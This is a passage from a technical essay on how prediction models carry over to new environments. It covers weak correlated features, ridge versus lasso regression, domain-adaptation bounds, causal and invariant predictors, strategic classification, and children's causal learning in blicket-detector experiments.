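
Tsipras and colleagues assumed independent noise, which is rare in practice. Neighbouring pixels share the same lighting, and answers to a questionnaire share the mood of the person who filled it in. If every pair of weak features has a noise correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

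ρ + (1 − ρ)/d

Adding features shrinks the second term but not the first. The table gives the accuracy of the average, without the strong feature, when η = 0.03.

| Weak features | Independent noise | Independent noise, after the 0.06 move | Noise correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 17.1% | 61.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 61.7% |
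| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 61.8% |

A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of features would be too small to detect in most datasets, yet it reduces the combined accuracy of 10,000 features from 99.9% to about 62%, the same accuracy that 99 independent features would give.

But a model can sometimes cancel shared noise. Suppose another 10,000 features have the same shared noise but no relation to the label, like pixels from the background of an X-ray. Subtracting their average from the weak features' average removes the shared noise and raises accuracy from 62% to about 98%. The ceiling applies only to noise that no combination of the features can remove. This subtraction may work less well on a new scanner if it affects the background differently from the lungs.

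### Independent changes cancel and common changes do not

The 0.06 move shifts every weak feature in the same harmful direction. At a new hospital, some features' signals might instead be stronger and others weaker. Suppose each feature's signal changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03, equal to the signal's original size. Each feature then has a 16% chance of reversing direction.

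If the changes are independent, about 1,600 of the 10,000 features reverse in every new environment. The average change has a standard deviation of only 0.0003, so the model stays 99.9% accurate. If one common change of the same size affects all the features, they all reverse together in 16% of environments, and in those environments the model does worse than chance. The single strong feature would beat the model in about a third of environments. Someone who studied only one weak feature could not tell the two cases apart, because it reverses equally often in both.

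Most real changes probably fall in between, with a partial correlation between the changes in any two features.

| Correlation between changes | Average accuracy in new environments | Environments where the model is worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 8% |
| 1 | 83% | 16% |

A slight correlation does much less harm here than it did with noise, because these changes are only as large as the signal, while the noise was 33 times larger. But if the changes were three times as large, a correlation of 0.1 would leave the model worse than chance in about 15% of environments.

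In-distribution accuracy is 99.9% in every row, so testing a model at the original hospital cannot show whether it will fail elsewhere. To judge whether the features will change together, developers need data from several environments or knowledge of how the features arise.

### Learning weak signals from limited data

The calculation so far assumes that the direction of every feature is known, but in practice an algorithm has to estimate it. With 100 training cases, each feature's estimated signal has a standard error of 0.1, over three times the true signal of 0.03, so the estimate has the right sign only 62% of the time. Adding up all 10,000 features in their estimated directions still gives about 76% accuracy on new cases.

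If a cautious analyst kept only the features that pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, about 600 would remain, roughly 120 of them with the wrong sign. Adding up only these 600 features gives 67%. Many of the discarded features were useful, although nobody could have shown that any particular one was.

*Ridge regression* and *lasso regression* are common examples of these two approaches. Both choose the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which limits how far the model can fit noise. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, and lasso penalises the sum of their absolute sizes. When the features are unrelated to each other, ridge shrinks every weight by the same proportion, while lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each weight and sets any weight smaller than that amount to zero. For example, lasso might turn weights of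 0.5 and 0.05 into 0.4 and 0, while ridge might turn them into 0.25 and 0.025.

Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, compared both with a rule that ignores the features and predicts zero for everyone. They studied signals so weak that, as the data grow, this rule becomes almost as good as the best possible method. Ridge still beats it by a small margin if the penalty is strong enough. With the other constants set to 1 and suitable units, ridge's error minus the error of predicting zero is

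1/λ² − 2/λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is the cost of fitting noise and the second is the gain from fitting signal. A stronger penalty reduces both, but it reduces the cost faster. Ridge does worse than predicting zero when λ is below 0.5, does best at λ = 1, and keeps a small advantage however large λ becomes.

Lasso never beats predicting zero in this setting, whatever its penalty. It cannot separate weak signals from noise, so it keeps some useless features until the penalty is large enough to remove them all. Shen and Xiu tested the theory on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 cases and 300 features. When the features together explained 5% of the variation in the outcome, ridge beat predicting zero in over three quarters of the datasets, and lasso did so in no more than half. When the features explained 50% and only about a fifth of them had an effect,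 both methods did well and lasso was usually better.

Even with the best penalty, ridge regression recovers little of a weak signal. By Shen and Xiu's formula for unrelated features, the share of variation that ridge explains in new cases is roughly n/p times the square of the share the features truly explain, where n is the number of cases and p the number of features. If the true share is 5% and there are as many cases as features, ridge explains about 0.25%. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, showed that when features outnumber cases and the signal is very strong, the share ridge explains approaches n/p, which is a tenth if there are ten features per case.

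Regression without a penalty needs still more data. In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) calculated how much of the variation the features must really explain before such a regression can be expected to beat predicting the average. With 100 cases and 10 features, the threshold is about 12% in the most favourable design. It rises to about 19% when the features are lopsided and overlap, because a few unusual cases then have too much influence. Tipton applied the method to a study that predicted personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone use in 624 people. Ordinary regression could not be expected to beat the average, but ridge regression could. A model may therefore predict poorly because the features contain little information or because the study was too small to extract it.

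### Whether a few features would do

If only a few features mattered, developers could drop the rest and would have fewer possible sources of failure to check. Statisticians call a problem *sparse* when only a few features help predict the outcome and *dense* when many do.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested whether a few features are enough for prediction in six well-known economic datasets. Their method gives every candidate feature the same unknown probability of having an effect, and estimates that probability together with the amount of shrinkage. Only the data on murder rates in American states clearly favoured a handful of features. For American industrial production, the best models used about 30 of 130 features, but it was unclear from the data which 30 mattered. Averages of many models usually predicted new cases better than any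 one small model. Giannone and colleagues call the impression that a few features are enough an "illusion of sparsity", which arises when a method assumes from the start that most features have no effect.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) argued that the result in an earlier version of Giannone and colleagues' paper depends on what the method assumes about the sizes of the effects. Changing that assumption changed how sparse the data looked. The objection is serious because any such method needs an assumption of this kind. In the published version, Giannone and colleagues report simulations in which the method recovered the true degree of sparsity even though the effects did not fit the assumption. They also found that the method tended to overstate sparsity when the features explained only 5% of the variation.

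That last finding makes the murder data harder to interpret. Shen and Xiu tested ridge and lasso on updated or similar versions of five of these datasets, and on a larger dataset on stock returns. The table shows the percentage by which each method's squared error on new cases was lower than that of a simple benchmark. A negative number means the method did worse.

| Outcome | Features | Ridge | Lasso |
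|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return of the US stock market | 16 | 0.80 | −12.19 |
| Monthly returns of individual stocks | 920 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| US industrial production, beyond what its own past predicts | 119 | 3.49 | 3.69 |
| Economic growth in 90 countries | about 60 | 6.58 | −14.58 |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 0.48 | −1.01 |
| US court rulings on seized property, beyond a basic model | 138 | 1.89 | −3.43 |

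Ridge beat lasso in five of the six datasets, including the murder data. Shen and Xiu conclude that the features in those five may be weak, whether only a few of them matter or many do. The evidence is thin, though, because ridge's gain of 0.48% on the murder data varied by about 0.84 points from one split of the data to another, and a few extreme results account for most of lasso's loss on economic growth.

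Lasso can also predict well when thousands of features matter. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) studies data in which a few hidden factors drive both the features and the outcome, as a biological pathway might drive thousands of genes. Each gene is then a noisy measure of the same few factors, so a small selection can represent the rest. The paper proves that the upper limit on lasso's prediction error falls as the number of features grows. This is consistent with Shen and Xiu's result, because their assumptions rule out such heavy overlap.

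In such data, the selected features need not be especially important. Bratsberg and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis of breast cancer in which several different sets of 70 genes predicted survival equally well. A short list of genes may look like an explanation of the disease when it is only one of many interchangeable lists. Using a short list also gives little protection if the environment changes, because a change in the shared pathway would affect every list.

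No single method predicts best in every case. Abadie and Kasy (2017) found in *The Risk of Machine Learning* that ridge does better when every feature has some effect, while lasso performs reasonably over a wider range of cases. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports that sparse models of asset prices overtake dense ones once the number of candidate features becomes very large. However, its theoretical comparison uses a dense model whose penalty shrinks to zero, and Shen and Xiu had shown that such a model does worse than predicting zero when signals are weak.

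Shen and Xiu's theory also assumes that new cases come from the same process as the training data. Neither ridge nor lasso favours features that will be stable elsewhere, so both would give a large weight to the 90/10 cue described earlier.

### Does accuracy have to cost robustness?

The theorem's adversary lowers every weak feature in positive cases and raises it in negative ones, which requires knowing the label. Moving to a new hospital also changes the data, but Liu (2026) notes in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* that changes caused by the environment are less likely to depend on the individual case.

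In the 10,000-feature example, suppose a new scanner adds 0.06 to every weak feature in every case, whatever the label. The averages of almost all cases are now above zero, so the model classifies nearly every case as positive and its accuracy falls to 50%. This is easy to repair if half of the new cases are still positive, because subtracting each feature's new average restores 99.9% accuracy without any of the new labels. If the scanner instead shifts each feature by an independent random amount of about 0.06, the shifts cancel and accuracy hardly changes. A natural change pushes accuracy below chance only if it reverses the relation between most of the total signal and the label, as the colours did in the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. The theorem shows how bad such a reversal would be, but not how often one occurs.

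A second objection is that real data may allow a model to be both accurate and robust. People, for example, recognise objects well, and tiny changes to an image rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data rule out such a model by design. They answer that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even where a robust and accurate model exists, ordinary training may not find it.

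The results of their own image tests were mixed. On handwritten digits, adversarial training raised accuracy under a mild attack from 29% to 95% without lowering accuracy on ordinary images (99.3% before, 99.4% after). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it raised accuracy under one attack from 0.1% to 58% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 87%. They also trained a simple linear model to tell fives from sevens using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added weaker pixels, ordinary accuracy rose and robustness fell, just as in the artificial data. The size of the trade-off thus seems to depend on how accurate a model can be using only the strong, stable features.

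Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, tried to keep both kinds of feature by training a network with two halves, one for robust features and one for fragile ones. On CIFAR-10, the two halves together classified 94.1% of ordinary images correctly. The robust half alone scored 88.7%, and 39.9% under attack, as good as adversarial training. The user can choose between accuracy and robustness for each prediction, but these results don't show that a single prediction rule can achieve both.

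Liu's own contribution is a formula for when a trade-off should appear. Let A be a model's accuracy and S the share of its predictions that a change in the data leaves the same. With two equally common classes, accuracy after the change is

AS + (1 − A)(1 − S)

The first term counts right answers that stay right, and the second counts wrong answers that flip to right. The formula assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to flip, which is often untrue. If S is 80%, raising A from 90% to 95% raises accuracy after the change from 74% to 77%. If S is 40%, the same improvement lowers it from 42% to 41%. By this formula, a more accurate model does worse after the change only when the change flips more than half of its predictions.

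Liu also traces some of the disagreement to the word "robust". A researcher can compare the prediction on an altered case with the original label, with the model's earlier prediction, or with the label the altered case ought to have. The choice affects how to read the theorem, because once the adversary has moved all the weak features, a positive case looks exactly like a negative one in which the strong feature is wrong. If the label is a laboratory test result, the patient still has the disease and the model has made a mistake. But if the label is whatever a careful reader would conclude from the same features, the reader would change the answer too, and the model would be right to change its prediction.

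## Mathematical results on when a model carries over to new data

Data from one hospital cannot show whether a model's features will correlate with the outcome in the same direction at another, so every mathematical guarantee about new data assumes that something stays the same. These guarantees differ in what they assume and in how much accuracy they sacrifice.

### When only the mix of cases changes

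The simplest assumption is covariate shift, in which only the mix of patients differs. If the training data also include every kind of patient at the new hospital, a condition called *overlap*, developers can calculate how well a model will do at that hospital without knowing any outcomes there. They count each old patient more or less heavily, depending on how common that kind of patient is at the new hospital.

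In the pneumonia example from the first section, a fever clinic raised the share of feverish patients from 32% to 64%. Each feverish patient in the old records therefore counts 64/32 = 2 times, and every other patient counts 36/68 = 0.53 times. The rule "pneumonia if there is a fever" was right for 80% of the old patients. It is right for 66% of the reweighted patients, which will also be its accuracy at the new clinic. No other rule based on fever would do better, because the new mix of patients is harder to classify.

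Reweighting becomes unreliable when some kinds of cases were rare in training. If patients over 90 make up 0.1% of 10,000 training patients and 20% of the new patients, each of the ten in the training data gets a weight of 200, and a fifth of the estimate depends on those ten people.

Many weak features make this worse, because small shifts in the same direction add up. If 10,000 unrelated features each shift by 6% of a standard deviation, their average shifts by six of its own standard deviations, so almost no new case looks like an old one. Zhao points out that estimating the right weights for so many features is itself an out-of-distribution problem. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) avoids the need for overlap by assuming that the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. This helps only if the same sum holds outside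 the range of the training data.

### A limit on the error in a new environment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on a model's error that does not require P(Y|X) to stay the same. It applies to yes-or-no predictions. Let H be the set of models the developer is choosing from, such as all weighted sums of the features. For every model h in H,

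ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

- ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the model's error rates in the old and new environments.
- ½d measures how much the inputs have changed. Take two models in H, find how often they disagree in each environment, and note the difference between the two rates. ½d is the largest such difference for any pair of models.
- λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model in H can achieve.

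To prove the bound, let h* be the model with that lowest total. If h is wrong about a new case, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on new cases. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on old cases. On any old case where they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the old disagreement is at most the sum of their old errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

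In the example with the 90/10 cue, the two cues conflict in 26% of training cases and 74% of new ones, so the bound's ½d term is 48 points. The causal rule has the lowest total error across the two environments, 20% in each, so λ is 40 points.

| | 90/10 rule | Causal rule | Causal rule, if H excludes the 90/10 cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old error | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| ½d | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| λ | 40% | 40% | 40% |
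| Limit on new error | 98% | 108% | 60% |
| Actual new error | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The limit is close to the true error for the 90/10 rule, but it is above 100% for the causal rule and so guarantees nothing. Because ½d and λ are the same for every model in H, the limit is always lowest for the model with the lowest old error, which here is the shortcut. The limit for the causal rule falls only if the developer removes the other cue from H in advance.

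In *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) generalized this last step. They assume that there is overlap, that the features include all direct causes of the outcome, and that the relation between those causes and the outcome stays the same. If the causes fully determine the outcome, the limit for a model restricted to causes is never higher than the limit for a model that may use any of the features. If the outcome is partly random, the same is true of the highest limit over all possible new environments. The result compares only limits, so a model with a lower limit can still make more errors at a particular hospital.

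Developers can estimate d without any new outcomes, by training another model to tell old cases from new ones. If it can't, the inputs have changed little in any way that matters to models of that kind. They can't estimate λ this way, because it depends on the new outcomes. The estimate of d also adds a term to the limit:

4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

Here m is the number of cases from each environment, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and V measures how flexible the models in H are. For weighted sums, V is one more than the number of features. With 10,000 features and a million cases from each environment, this term alone exceeds 200 percentage points.

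The bound also suggests training on features transformed so that old and new cases look alike, which makes d small. Zhao warns that this can raise λ, because information that identifies a hospital may also help predict the outcome.

### No method works for every change

Suppose a model is trained on data from a hospital that treats only adults, and a second hospital also treats children. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that every child's diagnosis in one is the opposite of that child's diagnosis in the other. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any method produces the same model. Each prediction about a child is right in exactly one world, so in at least one world the model is wrong about at least half of the children.

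Zhao uses this argument to prove a proposition about any region of inputs without training data. Adding more adult patients to the training data or using a better algorithm would make no difference. Overlap between the training inputs and the new ones doesn't help either if the relation between features and diagnosis can change without limit, because next year's adults could then have different diagnoses in the two worlds.

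Developers can respond by collecting data on children, by assuming something about how children resemble adults, or by allowing the model to give no answer. Zhao describes recent work on the last option. An algorithm examines unlabelled cases from the new environment and either returns a model with a guarantee of low error or rejects the new data.

### The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors

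Knowing the causes of the outcome can justify an assumption strong enough to give a guarantee. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that a causal model generally predicts as well after an *intervention* as before it. An intervention is a change that someone makes to a variable from outside, such as a hospital giving every patient paracetamol.

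Suppose the features include all the direct causes of Y, and Y is always the same function of those causes plus the same kind of noise. Suppose also that everything else may change, including how common each cause is and how every other feature relates to Y. Then the best predictor based on the causes alone has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a version of this.

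The proof compares predictors by their worst-case error across environments. The causal predictor's squared error is the variance of the noise, which is the same in every environment. In one possible environment, the features it doesn't use are random numbers unrelated to Y. No predictor can have an error below the noise variance there, so none has a better worst case than the causal one.

The theorem assumes only that some relation stays the same across environments. Causal knowledge gives a reason to expect this, since a physical mechanism should not depend on which cases it is applied to. With data from several environments, developers can check whether a relation was the same in all of them. But as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress, no test on the training data can show that it will also hold in a new environment.

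Peters and colleagues reverse the argument to discover causes. They collect all the models whose predictions are equally accurate in every setting, and the causal model is very likely to be among them. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, goes further and formulates causality as the solution to a risk-minimisation problem. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, also approaches causality through robustness.

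### What the guarantee costs

A variant of the model that Arjovsky and colleagues used, again with X₁ as the cause of Y and X₂ as its effect, shows the price of this protection:

Y = X₁ + noise  
X₂ = sY + noise

X₁ and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The strength of the outcome's influence on its effect is s, which can differ between environments. If s = 1 in training, ordinary regression predicts Y as (X₁ + X₂)/2. In a new environment, this prediction has a mean squared error of (s² − 3s + 3)/2, while predicting Y from X₁ alone always has a mean squared error of 1.

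| s in the new environment | Both features, trained at s = 1 | Cause alone | Both features, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If nothing changes, discarding the effect doubles the error. The cause alone predicts better only if s falls below about 0.38, a loss of more than 60% of the link's strength, or rises above about 2.62, because the old weight on X₂ is then too large. The two-feature model's error grows without limit as s becomes more extreme, so the cause alone has the better worst case.

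The average case is less clear. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied a similar model in which s varies at random around zero from one environment to the next. They proved that using the causes alone then does better on average than regression on the pooled data, because the values of s in a few training environments rarely average exactly zero and the regression relies on the accidental link that results. With very many environments this advantage disappears. If s instead varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, pooling many environments reduces the regression's reliance on X₂ but does not remove it. X₂ gets a weight of only 1/4, and the average error is 0.75, compared with 1 for the cause alone.

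For some tasks, predicting from causes alone would be impractical. Tople and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a disease may require its symptoms, which are effects. Anyone using such a model has to assume that nobody will interfere with the symptoms, for example by taking paracetamol for a fever.

### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a compromise between ordinary regression, which assumes that nothing changes, and the causal predictor, which protects against changes of any size. The method needs an *anchor*, a variable such as the hospital or year that affects the data but is not affected by anything in the system.

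If a model's estimates are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another, part of its error depends on the hospital. Anchor regression splits the squared error into the part the anchor can predict and the rest, and then minimises

(rest) + γ × (part the anchor predicts)

With γ = 1, the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between hospitals. As γ grows, the method approaches the causal predictor under some further conditions, mainly that the anchor affects Y only through the features.

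In their example, an anchor A is +1 or −1, H is a hidden confounder, and

X = A + H + noise  
Y = X + 2H + noise

H and the noise terms again have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary regression gives X a weight of 1.67 because X also carries information about H. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. The table shows the squared error of each method when a new environment adds a fixed amount to X.

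| Amount added to X | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | True causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1, as in training | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that anchor regression has the smallest worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training, or about 2.24 times as large when γ = 5. The guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. These can include shifts in a hidden confounder, which the causal predictor does not protect against.

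The theorem also covers only changes that add something to a variable. In the X₁ and X₂ example, every variable averages zero in every environment, so an anchor that identifies the environment predicts none of the error. Anchor regression then gives the same coefficients as ordinary regression for every γ above zero, and it fails just as badly when s reverses.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed *invariant risk minimisation* for cases like that one, and for data such as photographs, where nobody has a list of candidate causes. It works in these steps:

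1. Collect labelled data from several environments and keep a record of which case came from which.
2. Learn a *representation*, a function that turns the raw input into new features.
3. Find the best final prediction rule on top of those features for each environment separately.
4. Accept only representations for which one rule is the best in every environment, and choose the one with the lowest average error.

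Suppose the training environments have s = 1 and s = 2. If the representation keeps only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both environments. If it keeps only X₂, the best weight is 2/3 when s = 1 and 4/9 when s = 2, so the method rejects it. Checking every representation is impractical, so developers add a penalty to the ordinary error. The penalty measures how steeply each environment's error would change if the shared rule changed slightly. When the rule is the best one for an environment, that slope is zero.

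Even in this small example, two training environments are too few to distinguish the cause from other features. The single feature (X₂ − X₁)/2 also has a best weight of 1 in both, and its average error is 1, the same as for the cause alone. At s = −1, its error is 6.5. A third training environment with s = 3 would rule it out, because its best weight there is about 0.71.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved how general this problem is. In their model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for others, called *environmental* features. The observed data are a function of both kinds of feature, and the learner has unlimited data from each training environment.

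When that function is linear, the method succeeds if there are more training environments than environmental features and fails otherwise. Requiring a weighted sum of the environmental features to look stable in one environment puts one condition on the weights, so with 100 features there are enough weights to satisfy up to 100 conditions. The resulting sum looks invariant in every training environment, and adding it to the truly invariant features lowers the error, so the method includes it. If 10,000 weak features were all environmental, developers would need data from more than 10,000 hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that a predictor using only environmental features can pass the test and beat the invariant one wherever those features are strong enough.

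When the function is not linear, the method can fail even with more environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features on cases resembling the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all others. With 1,000 environmental features and a typical choice of constants, it would differ from a predictor that always uses only the invariant features on fewer than one training case in 10⁵⁴. In an environment far enough from the training data, it relies on the unstable features almost everywhere, and if their correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong in nearly 97.5% of cases or more.

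This last result shows that the method's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Similar proofs apply to several later variants, including one that penalises differences in error rate between training environments.

A more modest method, *group distributionally robust optimisation*, minimises the model's error in the training environment where that error is highest. The error on any mixture of the training environments can't exceed this highest error, because it is a weighted average of the separate errors. But as Zhao notes, the method cannot protect a group that is missing from the training data.

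### Must a model that adapts have learned the causes?

The causal guarantee shows that knowing the causes is enough for a certain kind of robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a converse, that any agent that makes near-optimal decisions after a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions from observations, such as a doctor or a classifier.

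The theorem has four main assumptions.

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine how good the decision was. Diagnosis fits this, but steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that adapting requires some knowledge.
- Someone tells the agent what has changed, but it cannot retrain on new outcomes.
- The agent copes with every *local intervention* on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and with random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.

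The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a doctor treats everyone when the chance of pneumonia is above 50%, and no one otherwise. A researcher asks whether the doctor would treat patients in hypothetical wards where an accident gives pneumonia to a random share q of patients and leaves the rest as they were. If p is the ordinary rate of pneumonia, the rate in such a ward is q + (1 − q)p. A doctor who starts treating when q passes 37.5% must be acting as if p were 20%. Repeating the questions for a ward where everyone has been made to smoke and for one where nobody smokes shows how much the doctor thinks smoking raises the risk.

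If the decisions are perfect, this procedure recovers the whole causal structure behind the outcome, except in finely balanced cases where some variable has no effect on the best decision. The procedure gets the probabilities slightly wrong when the decisions are slightly imperfect, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt confirmed this pattern in 1,000 simulated environments.

The theorem also shows that a model may need information about cause and effect that its training data cannot provide. Records of fever and pneumonia at one hospital fit "pneumonia causes fever" and "fever causes pneumonia" equally well. If a drug then removes every patient's fever, the rate of pneumonia stays at 20% in the first case but falls to 6% in the second. No method can reliably predict the drug's effect from the records without other information about which condition causes the other.

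Here, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not contain anything like a causal diagram. The theorem also requires extreme robustness. A pneumonia model that only has to cope with older patients and a new scanner could succeed with far less causal knowledge, and Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal structure. They also expected the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses that case.

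### When people respond to the model

Using a model can also cause a shift in the data. If a bank's customers learn which features raise their credit scores, they may change those features. Researchers call this problem *strategic classification*.

In the X₁ and X₂ example, let Y be a borrower's ability to repay, X₁ income and X₂ bank balance, with s = 1. Applicants can raise their balance for a month by borrowing from relatives. If everyone raises it by k, the prediction (X₁ + X₂)/2 becomes too high by k/2, and its squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + k²/4. Income alone has a squared error of 1, so it predicts better once k exceeds about 1.41. If applicants instead raise their incomes by k, their ability to repay and their balances also rise by k, and the accuracy of both predictors stays the same.

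Góis, Günlük and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, proved three results about such situations.

- If the noise is limited in a certain way, a classifier that uses only causal features has the lowest possible error after any sufficiently large response by users.
- Without that condition, the error of an optimal classifier after the response has one part due to bias in the new environment and another due to ignoring available features. Causal classifiers have an advantage when avoiding the bias saves more than ignoring the features costs.
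- Using causal features can bring the long-term interests of the institution and its users into line, whereas earlier work had emphasised the social costs of this approach.

The first result, like the worst-case guarantee, supports using causal features when changes are large. A small response may leave the other features useful, as in the bank example when k is below 1.41. Góis and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data, so their tests don't show how large real responses are.

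A prediction can also change the outcome, which researchers call a *performative* effect. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk of death is above 15%. A group with a 20% risk receives treatment, and its death rate falls to 10%. If developers retrain the model on the new records without recording who was treated, it will estimate the group's risk at 10%. The hospital will then stop treating the group, and its death rate will return to 20%. Using only causal features doesn't prevent this, because the model still leaves out treatment, which is also a cause of the outcome. Recording who was treated would let developers estimate the risk without treatment, provided that some similar patients went untreated.

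## Psychological experiments on how people learn and use causes

The guarantees for causal predictors help only someone who knows the causes. People may cope with change better than models do because they learn causes from experience and adjust when a cause changes. Psychologists have tested whether people learn causes this way by giving them small, unfamiliar systems and asking what makes them work. Most of these experiments end before anything changes, so they give only indirect evidence about how well people cope with change.

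### What an intervention adds to a correlation

Suppose a woman goes to a party every other evening. She drinks wine at 80% of parties and on 20% of quiet evenings. Parties keep her awake, so she sleeps badly after 70% of parties and 10% of quiet evenings, whether or not she has had wine. The table shows how often she sleeps badly.

| | With wine | Without wine |
|---|---|---|
| All evenings, drinking as usual | 58% | 22% |
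| Parties only | 70% | 70% |
| All evenings, when a coin toss decides whether she drinks | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, wine looks harmful. Comparing parties only with other parties corrects the mistake, but only if she thinks to record them. The coin toss works even if she never suspects the parties, because she no longer drinks more at parties than at home. If she gave up wine, a model trained on the first row would predict bad sleep on 22% of nights, but she would have it on 40%.

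Adults can learn about causes from both observation and intervention. Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, asked people to work out the structure of a causal system in three tasks. Participants had some success from observation alone, and did substantially better when they could intervene and watch the effects.

### Children and the blicket detector

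The blicket detector is a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. An experimenter secretly controls the box. *Detecting blickets* (2000) describes three early studies with children aged two to four.

In 2001 the psychologist Alison Gopnik and three colleagues used the box to test whether three- and four-year-olds can tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it. In one task, block A set off the box, block B did not, and then the box went off twice with both blocks on it. In a second task, each block was tried alone three times. A set off the box every time, while B failed once and then set it off twice. In both tasks the box went off in two of B's three trials, but in the first task A was also on the box both times. Children nearly always called A a blicket. They called B a blicket 41% of the time in the first task and 81.5% in the second.

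Young children tend to answer yes to everything, which may explain the 41%. When the researchers had children aged about two and a half choose just one block, they chose A 78% of the time in the first task and split almost evenly in the second.

The children could also act on what they had learned. In another version, B did nothing, A started the music, and the experimenter then put B back beside A while the music continued. When asked to stop the music, 75% of the children removed only A, although they had never seen removing a block stop it. When B also started the music by itself, half removed both blocks at once. This was a modest success in a new situation, because the children had to predict the result of an action missing from their "training data".

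A later experiment by David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik tested a harder inference. Children first saw that about half of all blocks were blickets. Then two new blocks, A and B, set off the box together twice. Children always called B a blicket if A then failed to set off the box by itself, but only 31% of the time if A succeeded.

Simple probability gives a similar pattern. Four possibilities are equally likely at the start: both blocks are blickets, only A is, only B is, or neither is. The joint success rules out "neither", so the probability that B is a blicket rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If A then fails alone, B must be the blicket. If A works alone, "both" and "only A" remain, and B's probability falls back to 1/2. The children's 31% was lower than this, though the youngest were at 50%.

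The best-known theory of learning by association, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, doesn't predict this result. The rule changes the strength of only the cues that are present, in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the prediction from all of them combined. B is absent from the last trial, so its strength should stay the same whatever A does. Psychologists have since modified the rule so that absent cues can lose strength, and the modified rule fits the result. The children's judgments alone therefore can't settle whether they were reasoning about causes, but their actions are stronger evidence that they were. When asked to start the music, they put B on the box by itself 84% of the time after seeing A fail, and 19% of the time after seeing A work.

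Four-year-olds can also use an intervention to work out which of two things causes the other. In a study by Laura Schulz and Gopnik, 16 children watched two puppets, X and Y, move together and learned that one "special" puppet made the other move. The joint movement could not show which puppet was special. The experimenter then visibly moved Y by hand, and X stayed still. If Y controlled X, X would have moved too, so X must be the special one. Children chose X 78% of the time, and 84% in a version with three puppets.

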